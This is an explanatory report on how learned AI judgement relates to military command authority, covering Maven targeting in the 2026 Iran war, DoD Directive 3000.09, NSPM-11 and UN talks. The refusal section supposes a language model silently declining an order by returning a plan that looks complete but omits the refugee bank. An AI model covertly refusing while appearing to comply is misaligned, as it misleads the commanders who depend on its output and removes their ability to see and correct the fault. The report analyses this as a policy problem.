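# Learned Machine Judgement and Human Command Authority in Military AI

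## What are command authority and learned machine judgement?

Command authority is the lawful power of a designated person to direct military forces, together with responsibility for the result. Learned judgement is a classification, forecast, recommendation or refusal that comes from patterns a computer model learned in training rather than from rules someone wrote for the case. Armed forces now use such models to sort intelligence, propose targets and draft plans. Sometimes a model's conclusion contradicts what the responsible officer believes or has ordered, which is called a divergence. How much weight the model's conclusion deserves depends on how military authority works and how models produce their output.

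### Orders and intent

In a military chain of command, each person answers to a superior, from the squad up to the civilian leadership. An order is a binding instruction that passes down this chain. A subordinate can be punished for disobeying a lawful order, and the commander who gave the order is responsible for its consequences. A general who delegates the planning of an attack to a staff remains responsible for the attack.

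Orders go out of date quickly because the enemy acts while the plan is being carried out. Commanders therefore add a short statement of intent, which gives the purpose and desired end of the operation, to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Suppose a battalion commander orders a company to hold a bridge until dawn so that enemy armour cannot reach the field hospital behind it. At two in the morning, scouts report that the enemy column has turned towards a ford upstream, and the company's captain cannot ask for new orders because the radio is jammed. She leaves one platoon at the bridge and takes the rest of the company to the ford. Most Western armies would want her to depart from the literal order in this way to serve its purpose.

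The doctrine behind her decision is mission command, in which a superior states the aim and the limits and leaves the method to subordinates. NATO's definition includes the phrase "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces the idea to the Prussian reforms of the 19th century, when armies began to move too fast, and over too great a distance, for one headquarters to direct every fight. The American strategist John Boyd compared it to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to give her wide freedom in how she does so. Under the opposite approach, detailed command, the superior also prescribes the method. Real armies work somewhere between the two, depending on the mission.

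Boyd's contract assumes a good deal about the captain. Her commander has probably trained with her, has some idea of what she will do when the plan fails, and can call her to account if she was wrong. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that officers should still extend mission command to AI agents, which are models with tools, memory and planning loops that let them carry out tasks on their own. Nichols bases part of the case on a home laboratory of hobby machines, which is weak evidence for battlefield use. But Nichols acknowledges that accountability does not carry over, because an agent ordered into a position does not become answerable for it as a person would. On this view, the human commander has to own all of the risk.

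### How learned judgement differs from a rule

In a rule-based system, a programmer writes the conditions. An air-defence program might classify an aircraft as a threat if it flies towards the ship above a certain speed without a civilian identification code. An officer can read this rule and work out how the program will treat a given radar track. A rule may be bad, and several thousand rules can interact in ways that nobody foresaw, but someone chose each rule and others can read it.

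A learned model's behaviour comes from training on examples, not from conditions written by a programmer. Its developers start with a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. They feed it examples, such as satellite images that analysts have labelled "launcher" or "lorry". They compare each output with the label and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the formula gets most of the examples right.

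Suppose a model takes two measurements of an object, its length *x*₁ and its heat *x*₂, and computes the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. If the score passes a threshold, the model outputs "launcher". Training sets the two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. If both are positive, a person can see from them that the model counts long, hot objects as launchers. A large language model is harder to interpret because it has billions of weights or more, arranged in many layers, and a single weight rarely corresponds to a simple property like length. The model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Its developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, and much of its tendency to decline certain requests comes from this later stage.

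So testers generally have to run a model on a new case to find out what it will conclude. Testing beforehand helps, but testers can only try the cases they think of, and success on those carries over unevenly to others. Nichols cites results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer could reasonably assume that a human subordinate who had done the harder task could also do the easier one. Test results also become outdated as models change. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the narrow systems the Pentagon fielded for years did one task and stayed fixed, whereas generative models (those that produce text, images or plans) do many tasks and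 change constantly.

### Advice, execution and refusal

Divergence can appear in a machine's advice, in how it carries out an order, or in its refusal to carry one out. The bridge example can illustrate all three.

A machine may only advise a commander. For example, a battalion commander expects the enemy at the bridge, while a forecasting program puts the probability of an attack at the ford at 70%. The commander can accept the forecast or override it before anything happens. Mistakes in this case come mostly from human habit. Officers may follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject it when it is right, which they call algorithm aversion.

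Now suppose the commander orders an uncrewed vehicle to guard the bridge and it drives to the ford instead. It may have done so for the same reason the captain did, or it may have misread the instruction or responded to a pattern in its training data that has nothing to do with the hospital. The commander learns of the departure only once it is under way and, at least for a while, cannot tell from headquarters whether it is a good one. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* lists such gaps between human intent and machine execution among the drawbacks of giving systems more freedom, though it adds that people also misunderstand and disobey one another.

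Refusal is a different case. The commander asks a language model for an artillery plan covering the far bank, where refugees have camped, and the model declines. If it declines openly, the commander knows at once to get the plan elsewhere. But the model can also refuse silently, by returning a plan that looks complete but leaves out the far bank, and the commander then relies on the plan without knowing about the gap. Armies have long experience of staff officers who object, captains who act on their own initiative and soldiers who will not fire, but much less of a subordinate that does a worse job without anyone noticing and cannot be put on trial.

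### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system is software that advises a human, who may accept or reject the advice. An autonomous weapon, which DoD Directive 3000.09 governs in the United States, selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Both can use the same underlying model but differ in how they use its output. For example, the box that an image-recognition model draws around a vehicle can be shown on an analyst's screen in a decision-support system or used to steer a missile in an autonomous weapon.

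Military writers describe the human's role in relation to a loop, the repeating cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system stops before a given action and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it proceeds unless a supervisor intervenes. With a human out of the loop, it acts without anyone approving or supervising the individual action. One force may use all three arrangements for different tasks. Army Cyber Command, which defends and attacks computer networks, is deciding task by task which to use. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that a human was in the loop for everything its AI agents did, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He expected to let the agents do more alone as they proved reliable.

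These labels describe the human's formal role but don't specify how much judgement the human exercises. An officer who approves eighty targets in ten minutes still counts as in the loop. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, who argues, without giving figures, that operators have so little time to review targeting packages that meaningful human control becomes hard to ensure. If he is right, a decision-support system can operate almost like an autonomous one without a change in its legal category.

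### Maven Smart System in the Iran war

Maven Smart System is the US military's main platform for organising intelligence, and the clearest case of learned judgement inside a working chain of command. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage for objects that might appear for only a moment. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts that Google, the original AI contractor, declined to renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees protested in 2018. The data-analytics company Palantir later became the main contractor. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using the system, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) described a memo that would give it stable, long-term funding. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves, according to Terrill's *US Marine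 Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. Image-recognition models mark objects in the imagery. When a user treats one of those objects as a threat, the software opens a targeting workflow, assesses the available aircraft and other assets, and gives a commander options. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the user can then choose an asset, order the strike and watch its effects through surveillance feeds. Since a person gives the order, Maven in this role is a decision-support system with a human in the loop.

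Until the autumn of 2026, the models in Maven included Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, which let users ask Maven questions in ordinary language. According to a BBC report carried in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts organised imagery in Maven and then fed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. A commander who reads such a brief may therefore be seeing the result of several learned judgements, each building on the one before, about what the image shows, whether it matters and what to include in the summary.

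The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and defence officials told Terrill's outlet that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, about 340 a day. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reported that users were running 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) through Maven daily.

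Accounts differ on how many of those targets the machine proposed. Kane and Chaudhry, citing *The Washington Post*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first day. But News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which summarises the *Post*'s reporting, reports that the system suggested "hundreds" of possible targets while planners prepared the attack, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The thousand is the number of targets struck. The smaller claim seems safer, though it too rests on two unnamed sources. The officials' totals also don't include how many machine proposals officers turned down, which would reveal the most about command authority.

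Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that planning a day of a thousand strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, as Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reported. Sankar is describing his own company's product. Taken at face value, his figures come to about fourteen seconds of human planning per strike, though other people may review the plan afterwards. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told AP that humans still make the crucial decisions and that AI lets them work at a new speed and scale. Toner and Feldstein can both be right, because the person still decides but has less time for each decision.

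Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, thinks people arguing over who decides are missing the larger risk. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that copies existing military tasks can repeat such errors faster. Lewis told O'Connor that checking the answer afterwards matters most. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry into the strike on a school in Minab when O'Connor's article appeared in late November.

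Claude has since left the system. After a dispute over limits on the model's use, the Pentagon announced on 5 October 2026 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that, according to Sankar, replacements were already in place and the change had no operational impact. The new models come from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Even if operations continued smoothly, the swap affects the learned judgement that officers rely on. The map and the approval steps can stay the same while the summaries and rankings come from differently trained models, and two models with similar test scores can still give different results for the same building.

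### GenAI.mil

Maven began with intelligence and targeting. GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025, gives the whole defence workforce access to commercial language models. It started with Google's Gemini and passed one million users in two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). By July 2026 it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In September the Pentagon was offering ChatGPT and Grok on the platform to 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The newest figure is more than 2 million users in one week, which suggests that around two thirds of those eligible used it (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

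Much military use of language models is office work, and special operations officials told a conference in May that they mainly wanted AI to take over administrative tasks. Some of this work also determines what drone operators know before a strike. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress that troops had used AI "bots" during the Iran war to turn top secret intelligence into a secret version within seconds, so that they could share it more easily with drone operators.

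## What do current rules say about who decides?

Nearly all the rules that governments have adopted or proposed leave the decision to use force with a person, but they contain much less about what that person should do when a model's conclusion contradicts their own. Most of these rules, including DoD Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on human judgement in the use of force, grew out of a worry about machines that choose their own targets. The directive does not cover the bots that rewrote top secret intelligence for drone operators, because the bots are not weapons.

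### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current version of a directive first issued in November 2012. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judged it to be more a clarification of the old policy than a change to it. The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

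Under the directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft, engages only targets that an operator has selected.) The directive's glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "judgment". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, American officials defended this looseness, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation, and that judgement over the use of force need not mean manual control of the weapon. Their argument has some merit, since a ship's crew with missiles seconds away cannot approve each interception, while a squad searching a village usually has time to look. But the directive does not tell an officer whether forty seconds is long enough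 to review a target. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of such weapons.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They check, among other things, the test plans, the legal review and whether the design leaves room for human judgement. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions or targets can require a new review. Some weapons are exempt, notably operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles from incoming attacks and target equipment, not people. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

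One clause in the directive covers divergence from what the commander wants. A weapon must complete its engagements within limits of time, area and circumstance consistent with "commander and operator intentions", or else break off or get more input from the operator. Suppose the battalion commander at the bridge authorises an armed uncrewed vehicle to attack enemy armour around the ford until dawn. If the column drives out of the area, the vehicle must hold fire or request operator input. But if its model labels an ambulance in the area as an armoured carrier, the vehicle fires within its limits and detects nothing wrong. This is an "unintended engagement" under the directive's definition, because the commander never meant to hit an ambulance. The clause cannot prevent it, because the vehicle can stop or request input only if it detects its departure from the commander's intent. The main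 protection against a confident mistake is the testing done beforehand.

The directive gives less guidance in the opposite case, where the operator has selected the vehicle as a target and the model classifies it as an ambulance. It requires that operators receive transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. It does not expressly require the system to report that its classification contradicts the operator's choice, or require the operator to pause if it does. If the weapon holds fire, the crew could reasonably log a failure, which the directive defines to include even a "perceived" loss of intended function.

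### Decision support under the directive

The directive covers weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and any autonomous or semi-autonomous system that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover a chatbot that drafts a targeting brief, no matter how much the brief influences the strike.

Targeting software that is part of a weapon system will often count as semi-autonomous. This category includes software that identifies potential targets, alerts operators to them and prioritises the selected ones, as long as an operator decides which to engage. Semi-autonomous weapons still need testing and a legal review, but they do not need senior approval. A program that proposes a thousand buildings to an officer may therefore not need the senior approval that a drone would need to select one vehicle on its own.

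The operator's choice is supposed to justify the difference. If Feldstein is right about how little time operators get with a targeting package, that choice is a weak safeguard. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore argues for treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the Pentagon's existing definitions. The CSIS proposal would cover the software where much of the decision is now made, but officials would still have to distinguish software that selects from software that summarises. The one-page briefs produced during the Iran war suggest that this would be hard, because leaving a doubt out of a summary can determine what the reader decides.

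Broader principles do apply to military AI outside weapons. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles require personnel to exercise appropriate judgement and care and to remain responsible for the AI they use. They also call for people to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. A 2021 memo added six tenets on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. But Alissa Czyz, who directed an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, said that a memo is not a department instruction in the Pentagon's hierarchy of rules.

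KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports the audit's findings on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the auditors also found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April 2026 and that only three of ten posts in the division responsible were filled. These shortfalls affect weapons too, because the directive requires their AI to be consistent with the same plan.

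### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, and covers AI in general, including the decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Its main purpose is to speed up adoption, but it also comes closer than any other US policy to a general account of how military AI should relate to command.

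The memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. This definition excludes machines, however good their forecasts. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives.

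The uncrewed vehicle that leaves the bridge for the ford is controllable if headquarters can see it leave and call it back. It is steerable if engineers can train or instruct it to stay at the bridge unless someone releases it. A model that silently refuses an order is not controllable in practice, because nobody can correct a fault they cannot see. Neither definition distinguishes a model that works against an order from one that correctly reports that the order rests on a mistake. An engineer who took steerability to mean agreement could produce a model that never contradicted a commander and was useless as an adviser.

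Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, takes the standard to mean that a model must be steerable to the commander's intent. That reading is sensible, but the definition refers only to "a given set of objectives" and does not specify who sets them. The captain at the bridge served her commander's intent by departing from his literal order. In her place, a model steered to the order would behave differently from one steered to the intent.

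Vendors face a stricter rule. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz both connect these provisions with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The provisions have a clear military rationale, since an officer who has planned an operation around a model should not lose it halfway through or find that an unannounced update has changed its recommendations. The rule plainly covers a remote shut-off, but it is less clear whether it covers a tendency to refuse that was trained into the model before delivery.

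Michael Horowitz, who oversaw autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, sees more continuity than change in the memorandum. He welcomes its emphasis on commanders' responsibility for using AI appropriately, but doubts that everyone will trust this White House to apply it. The sentence that makes commanders "responsible and accountable" is narrower than that emphasis suggests. It refers to the obligations set out just before it, on free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties, and does not mention a commander who follows a bad target recommendation or rejects a good one.

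### The overdue update

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. The new version has to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and the department must then review it every year. The Pentagon had not produced it by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by *The Washington Post*. The Pentagon had not publicly released a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains in force.

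An update could close or widen the gap on decision support, and it could define "appropriate", drop the phrase or leave it alone. Horowitz expected a revision anyway because the technology is changing quickly, and thought clearer text would help because many people outside the Pentagon now read a document written for its own staff. Nguyen wants Congress to put the rules into law once they are revised. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had already approved its own provisions.

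### The targeting doctrine and the new command

While the directive waits, the military has changed its guidance on how to choose targets. The Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg News obtained a copy, and NDTV carried its account. The doctrine describes current practice as using systems "in which a human initiates actions". A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

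This shift from a human in the loop to a human on the loop changes what happens by default, even though a human supervises the attack in both cases. Say the model identifies a lorry as a missile launcher and the officer is unsure. Her hesitation stops the strike if she has to initiate it, but lets it go ahead if she is only monitoring. To stop it then, she has to decide that the model is wrong and act before the weapon arrives.

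The doctrine also holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas, and for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tool they use. It states that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation is no replacement for human thinking. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

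A Pentagon official, asked about the changes, told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the disputed chapter, because the official described present practice and the chapter is about the future. The official did not say how long this practice would last. Doctrine also does not override policy, so a weapon that initiated its own attacks would still need the senior approvals in Directive 3000.09 unless it was exempt or received a waiver.

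The people who would operate many such weapons may soon have their own headquarters. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and the Pentagon wants it working by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces in large numbers. Hegseth's founding memo deals with investment, procurement and force structure, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a later memo, dated 30 November, that sets dates for nominating a commander, creating career fields in robotics and asking Congress for buying powers. Support in Congress looks uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support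 Looks Tenuous*. None of the reported material settles who prevails when an operator and a machine reach different conclusions, though a headquarters that trains the operators and shapes the purchases will influence the answer.

### China

In China, command authority belongs first to the Communist Party and then to officers. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and commanders share authority in their units with political commissars and Party committees. An officer who handed a decision to a machine would be giving away authority that is partly the Party's. This gives the Party a strong reason to keep people in charge, but it may also have a reason to favor software that carries out central instructions more faithfully than officers do.

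Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, quoted Chinese strategists who expected combat to become too fast for the human mind, forcing people to hand much of the decision-making to machines. More recent Chinese experiments, however, have kept within limits. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2024 that researchers at a military college had built a virtual commander that took the senior role in simulated wars but was confined to the laboratory.

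Beijing's diplomatic position is firmer in tone. Its 2021 paper on military AI calls for weapons to remain under human control at all times and for people to be able to suspend their operation. A 2022 Chinese paper for the UN talks described an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, runs without human control throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and evolves beyond human expectations. Few armies would want to build such a weapon, and one with an off switch could fall outside the description. The description also does not help an officer decide when to switch a weapon off.

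### NATO, Britain and the Political Declaration

NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI closely resemble the Pentagon's. They call for appropriate judgement and care, clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be live supervision, but it can also be setting the system's limits in advance. If the limits are set in advance, there may be no one watching when the model reaches a conclusion that the person who set them would have rejected.

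The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closer to the problem. It covers military AI generally, including decision support. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia, and it is not legally binding. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve AI to understand its limits, make informed judgements in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. It has no matching provision on algorithm aversion.

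### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2026, a group of government experts came close to a rule on human judgement that contradicts the machine's. Its draft required a person to check a target selected by AI before the strike. On 4 September, the last day of the session, American and Russian diplomats had this requirement removed, along with requirements that systems work "predictably" and "reliably" and that users take ethics into account. RTVI, relaying the *Post*, attributed the account to three people familiar with the closed meeting. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* summarises the same reporting. The US State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not answer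 the *Post*'s questions.

The American position is less contradictory than it first appears. Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions, which is close to requiring that they work predictably. But the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its directive, and it could not do that with a treaty. Requiring a check of every target would also go further than the directive, which lets an approved autonomous weapon engage without one.

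The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that member states gave the experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a call by 163 states in October for negotiations. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with limits on the rest. Even a strong treaty like this would deal mainly with weapons, but many of the learned judgements in the Iran war reached officers as advice.

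### The officer with a contrary result

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) notes that existing humanitarian law applies in the meantime. This law provides the most useful guidance for an individual decision. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Under the precautions in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

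An officer might be about to approve a strike on a building that her target list describes as a barracks when a program, after comparing the list with public maps and recent imagery, estimates a 40% chance that the building is now a school. NDTV reports that several targeting experts want something similar. They hope automated checks against sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review, which is clearly relevant after the strike on the school in Minab.

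The law of war gives her a good reason to look again if she has time. It does not settle whether a 40% estimate from software makes the building's civilian use "apparent", or how much checking is feasible with 300 other targets waiting. Directive 3000.09 probably does not apply, because the program is not a weapon. The targeting doctrine reportedly includes a caution against relying too much on AI, which she could cite as a reason to disregard the flag. Under NSPM-11 she has authority over the system and the means to correct it, but these are of little use if the error is in the target list.

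Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members need to recognise when not to delegate a decision, instead of defaulting to the machine's judgement. That is sound advice for an officer tempted to accept a target because the software proposed it, but the officer with the barracks on her list is tempted to dismiss the software's warning. No clear rule requires her to seek a second opinion, wait or give a written reason before she overrules it.

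## Why would a trained model reach a conclusion its commander rejects?

The officer with the barracks on her target list could judge the software's 40% figure more easily if she knew what had produced it. The program might have newer imagery than she does, or it might have learned to recognise schools in a country where they look different. A trained model and a commander can disagree for at least seven reasons, and several can apply at once. The number on the screen usually looks the same whether the reason favours the model or the commander.

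### Different information

A model and its commander often work from different evidence. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), and no commander can read them all. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) imagines armoured vehicles spread across a contested valley. The formation looks routine, but a model flags it because the vehicles are too dispersed for a defence and too irregularly placed for an attack. The soldiers take the flag seriously and ask whether the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They then look for radio signals and supply lorries that would fit either explanation, because the flag alone doesn't show which is right.

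The commander also has evidence that the model lacks. She may have heard an hour ago that an allied unit with broken identification beacons is crossing the same valley. Unless someone enters that report, the model will keep classifying the vehicles without it. Robert Brown, a retired general who had led US Army Pacific, told a 2019 conference that data analysis might make up 75% of one decision and 25% of another, as Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* reported. The percentages are illustrative, but Brown was right that the balance depends on how good the data is for the question.

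Sometimes the organisation has information that reaches neither the commander nor the model. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at a site in Minab, Iran, that US records listed as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility but that had become a school. The analyst recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. A model with access to the analyst's tool might have contradicted the target list, while one that read only the database would probably have agreed with it and given the commander no new information.

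### Proxy targets

To train a model, developers need labels that somebody can record. A commander wants to know whether a person is a lawful target and whether an attack would serve the operation, but no sensor measures either. Developers therefore use a proxy, something measurable that often goes with what she wants to know, such as resemblance to people whom analysts previously listed as fighters. Training estimates P(*z* | *x*), the probability of the proxy label *z* given the observations *x*, while the commander needs P(*y* | *x*), where *y* is what she wants to know. Where *z* and *y* differ, a model can pass every test its developers set and still be wrong for her purposes.

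Fortune (2024) summarised a possible case that Israeli intelligence sources described to journalists in 2024. They said a system called Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives from photos, phone data and social connections, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how many of those characteristics they matched. The training data reportedly included some civil defence workers. If the developers labelled them as operatives, the model would have learned to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of membership. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Israeli military denied the account and said it did not use AI to designate people as targets.

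The danger is greatest when fighters wear no uniform, because developers must then rely on assumptions about behaviour. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers use them heavily. Another system might classify any group of armed men as a target, even if they are hunting or celebrating. An officer who knows the district would have good reason to reject either result.

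Proxies can distort plans as well. Suppose developers train a planning model to maximise the number of enemy vehicles destroyed. If a commander asks it to defend the bridge, it may recommend chasing a retreating column for 20 kilometres, which would leave the field hospital unprotected. The plan scores well on the training measure but goes against the commander's intent.

### Records of past wars

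Even sensible labels come from military records, which reflect the enemies and doctrine of their time. If an army spends ten years fighting insurgents who bury bombs beside roads and almost never gather vehicles, a model trained on its patrol reports may rate a quiet road as dangerous and a line of parked lorries as harmless. In a later war against a conventional army, a commander who disagrees and sees the lorries as a threat is probably right.

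Records also leave things out systematically. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) describes how developers might treat Western church architecture as typical of protected buildings everywhere, which would make a mosque or a village shrine harder for the system to recognise. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) adds that a unit with bad communications may barely appear in the data, while a single busy sensor can dominate it. Enemies also hide their rarest and most valuable equipment, so the data contains few examples of what commanders most want to find.

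Past mistakes can enter the training data too. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. An inquiry found faults in the identification logic, procedures and equipment. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) warns that a model's training data and weights can now contain a comparable error, which can spread through sensor networks before anyone can stop it.

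A model's errors can end up in the data used to train its next version. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) points out that the data systems behind a decision also filter reports of its effects, so people infer outcomes instead of observing them. Suppose a model labels a lorry as a missile launcher, a strike destroys the lorry and nobody inspects the wreck. The database may then record one launcher destroyed. If engineers train the next version on that record, they will teach it the earlier guess as fact.

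### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the situation where it is used. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as a change in the joint probability of the features *X*, such as an object's shape and heat, and the label *Y*, such as "hostile". This definition covers several problems.

Sometimes the scenes a model sees change while the right answer for each scene stays the same. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model trained in forests may not recognise a tank in the desert. It adds that varied training images may not be enough. If engineers repeatedly tune a weapon on European test ranges, it can lose accuracy in tropical terrain even though its training data included the tropics, and people may not notice straight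 away. A drone could run a second program to check for unfamiliar conditions, but *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that limited onboard computing power restricts both the model and any such monitor.

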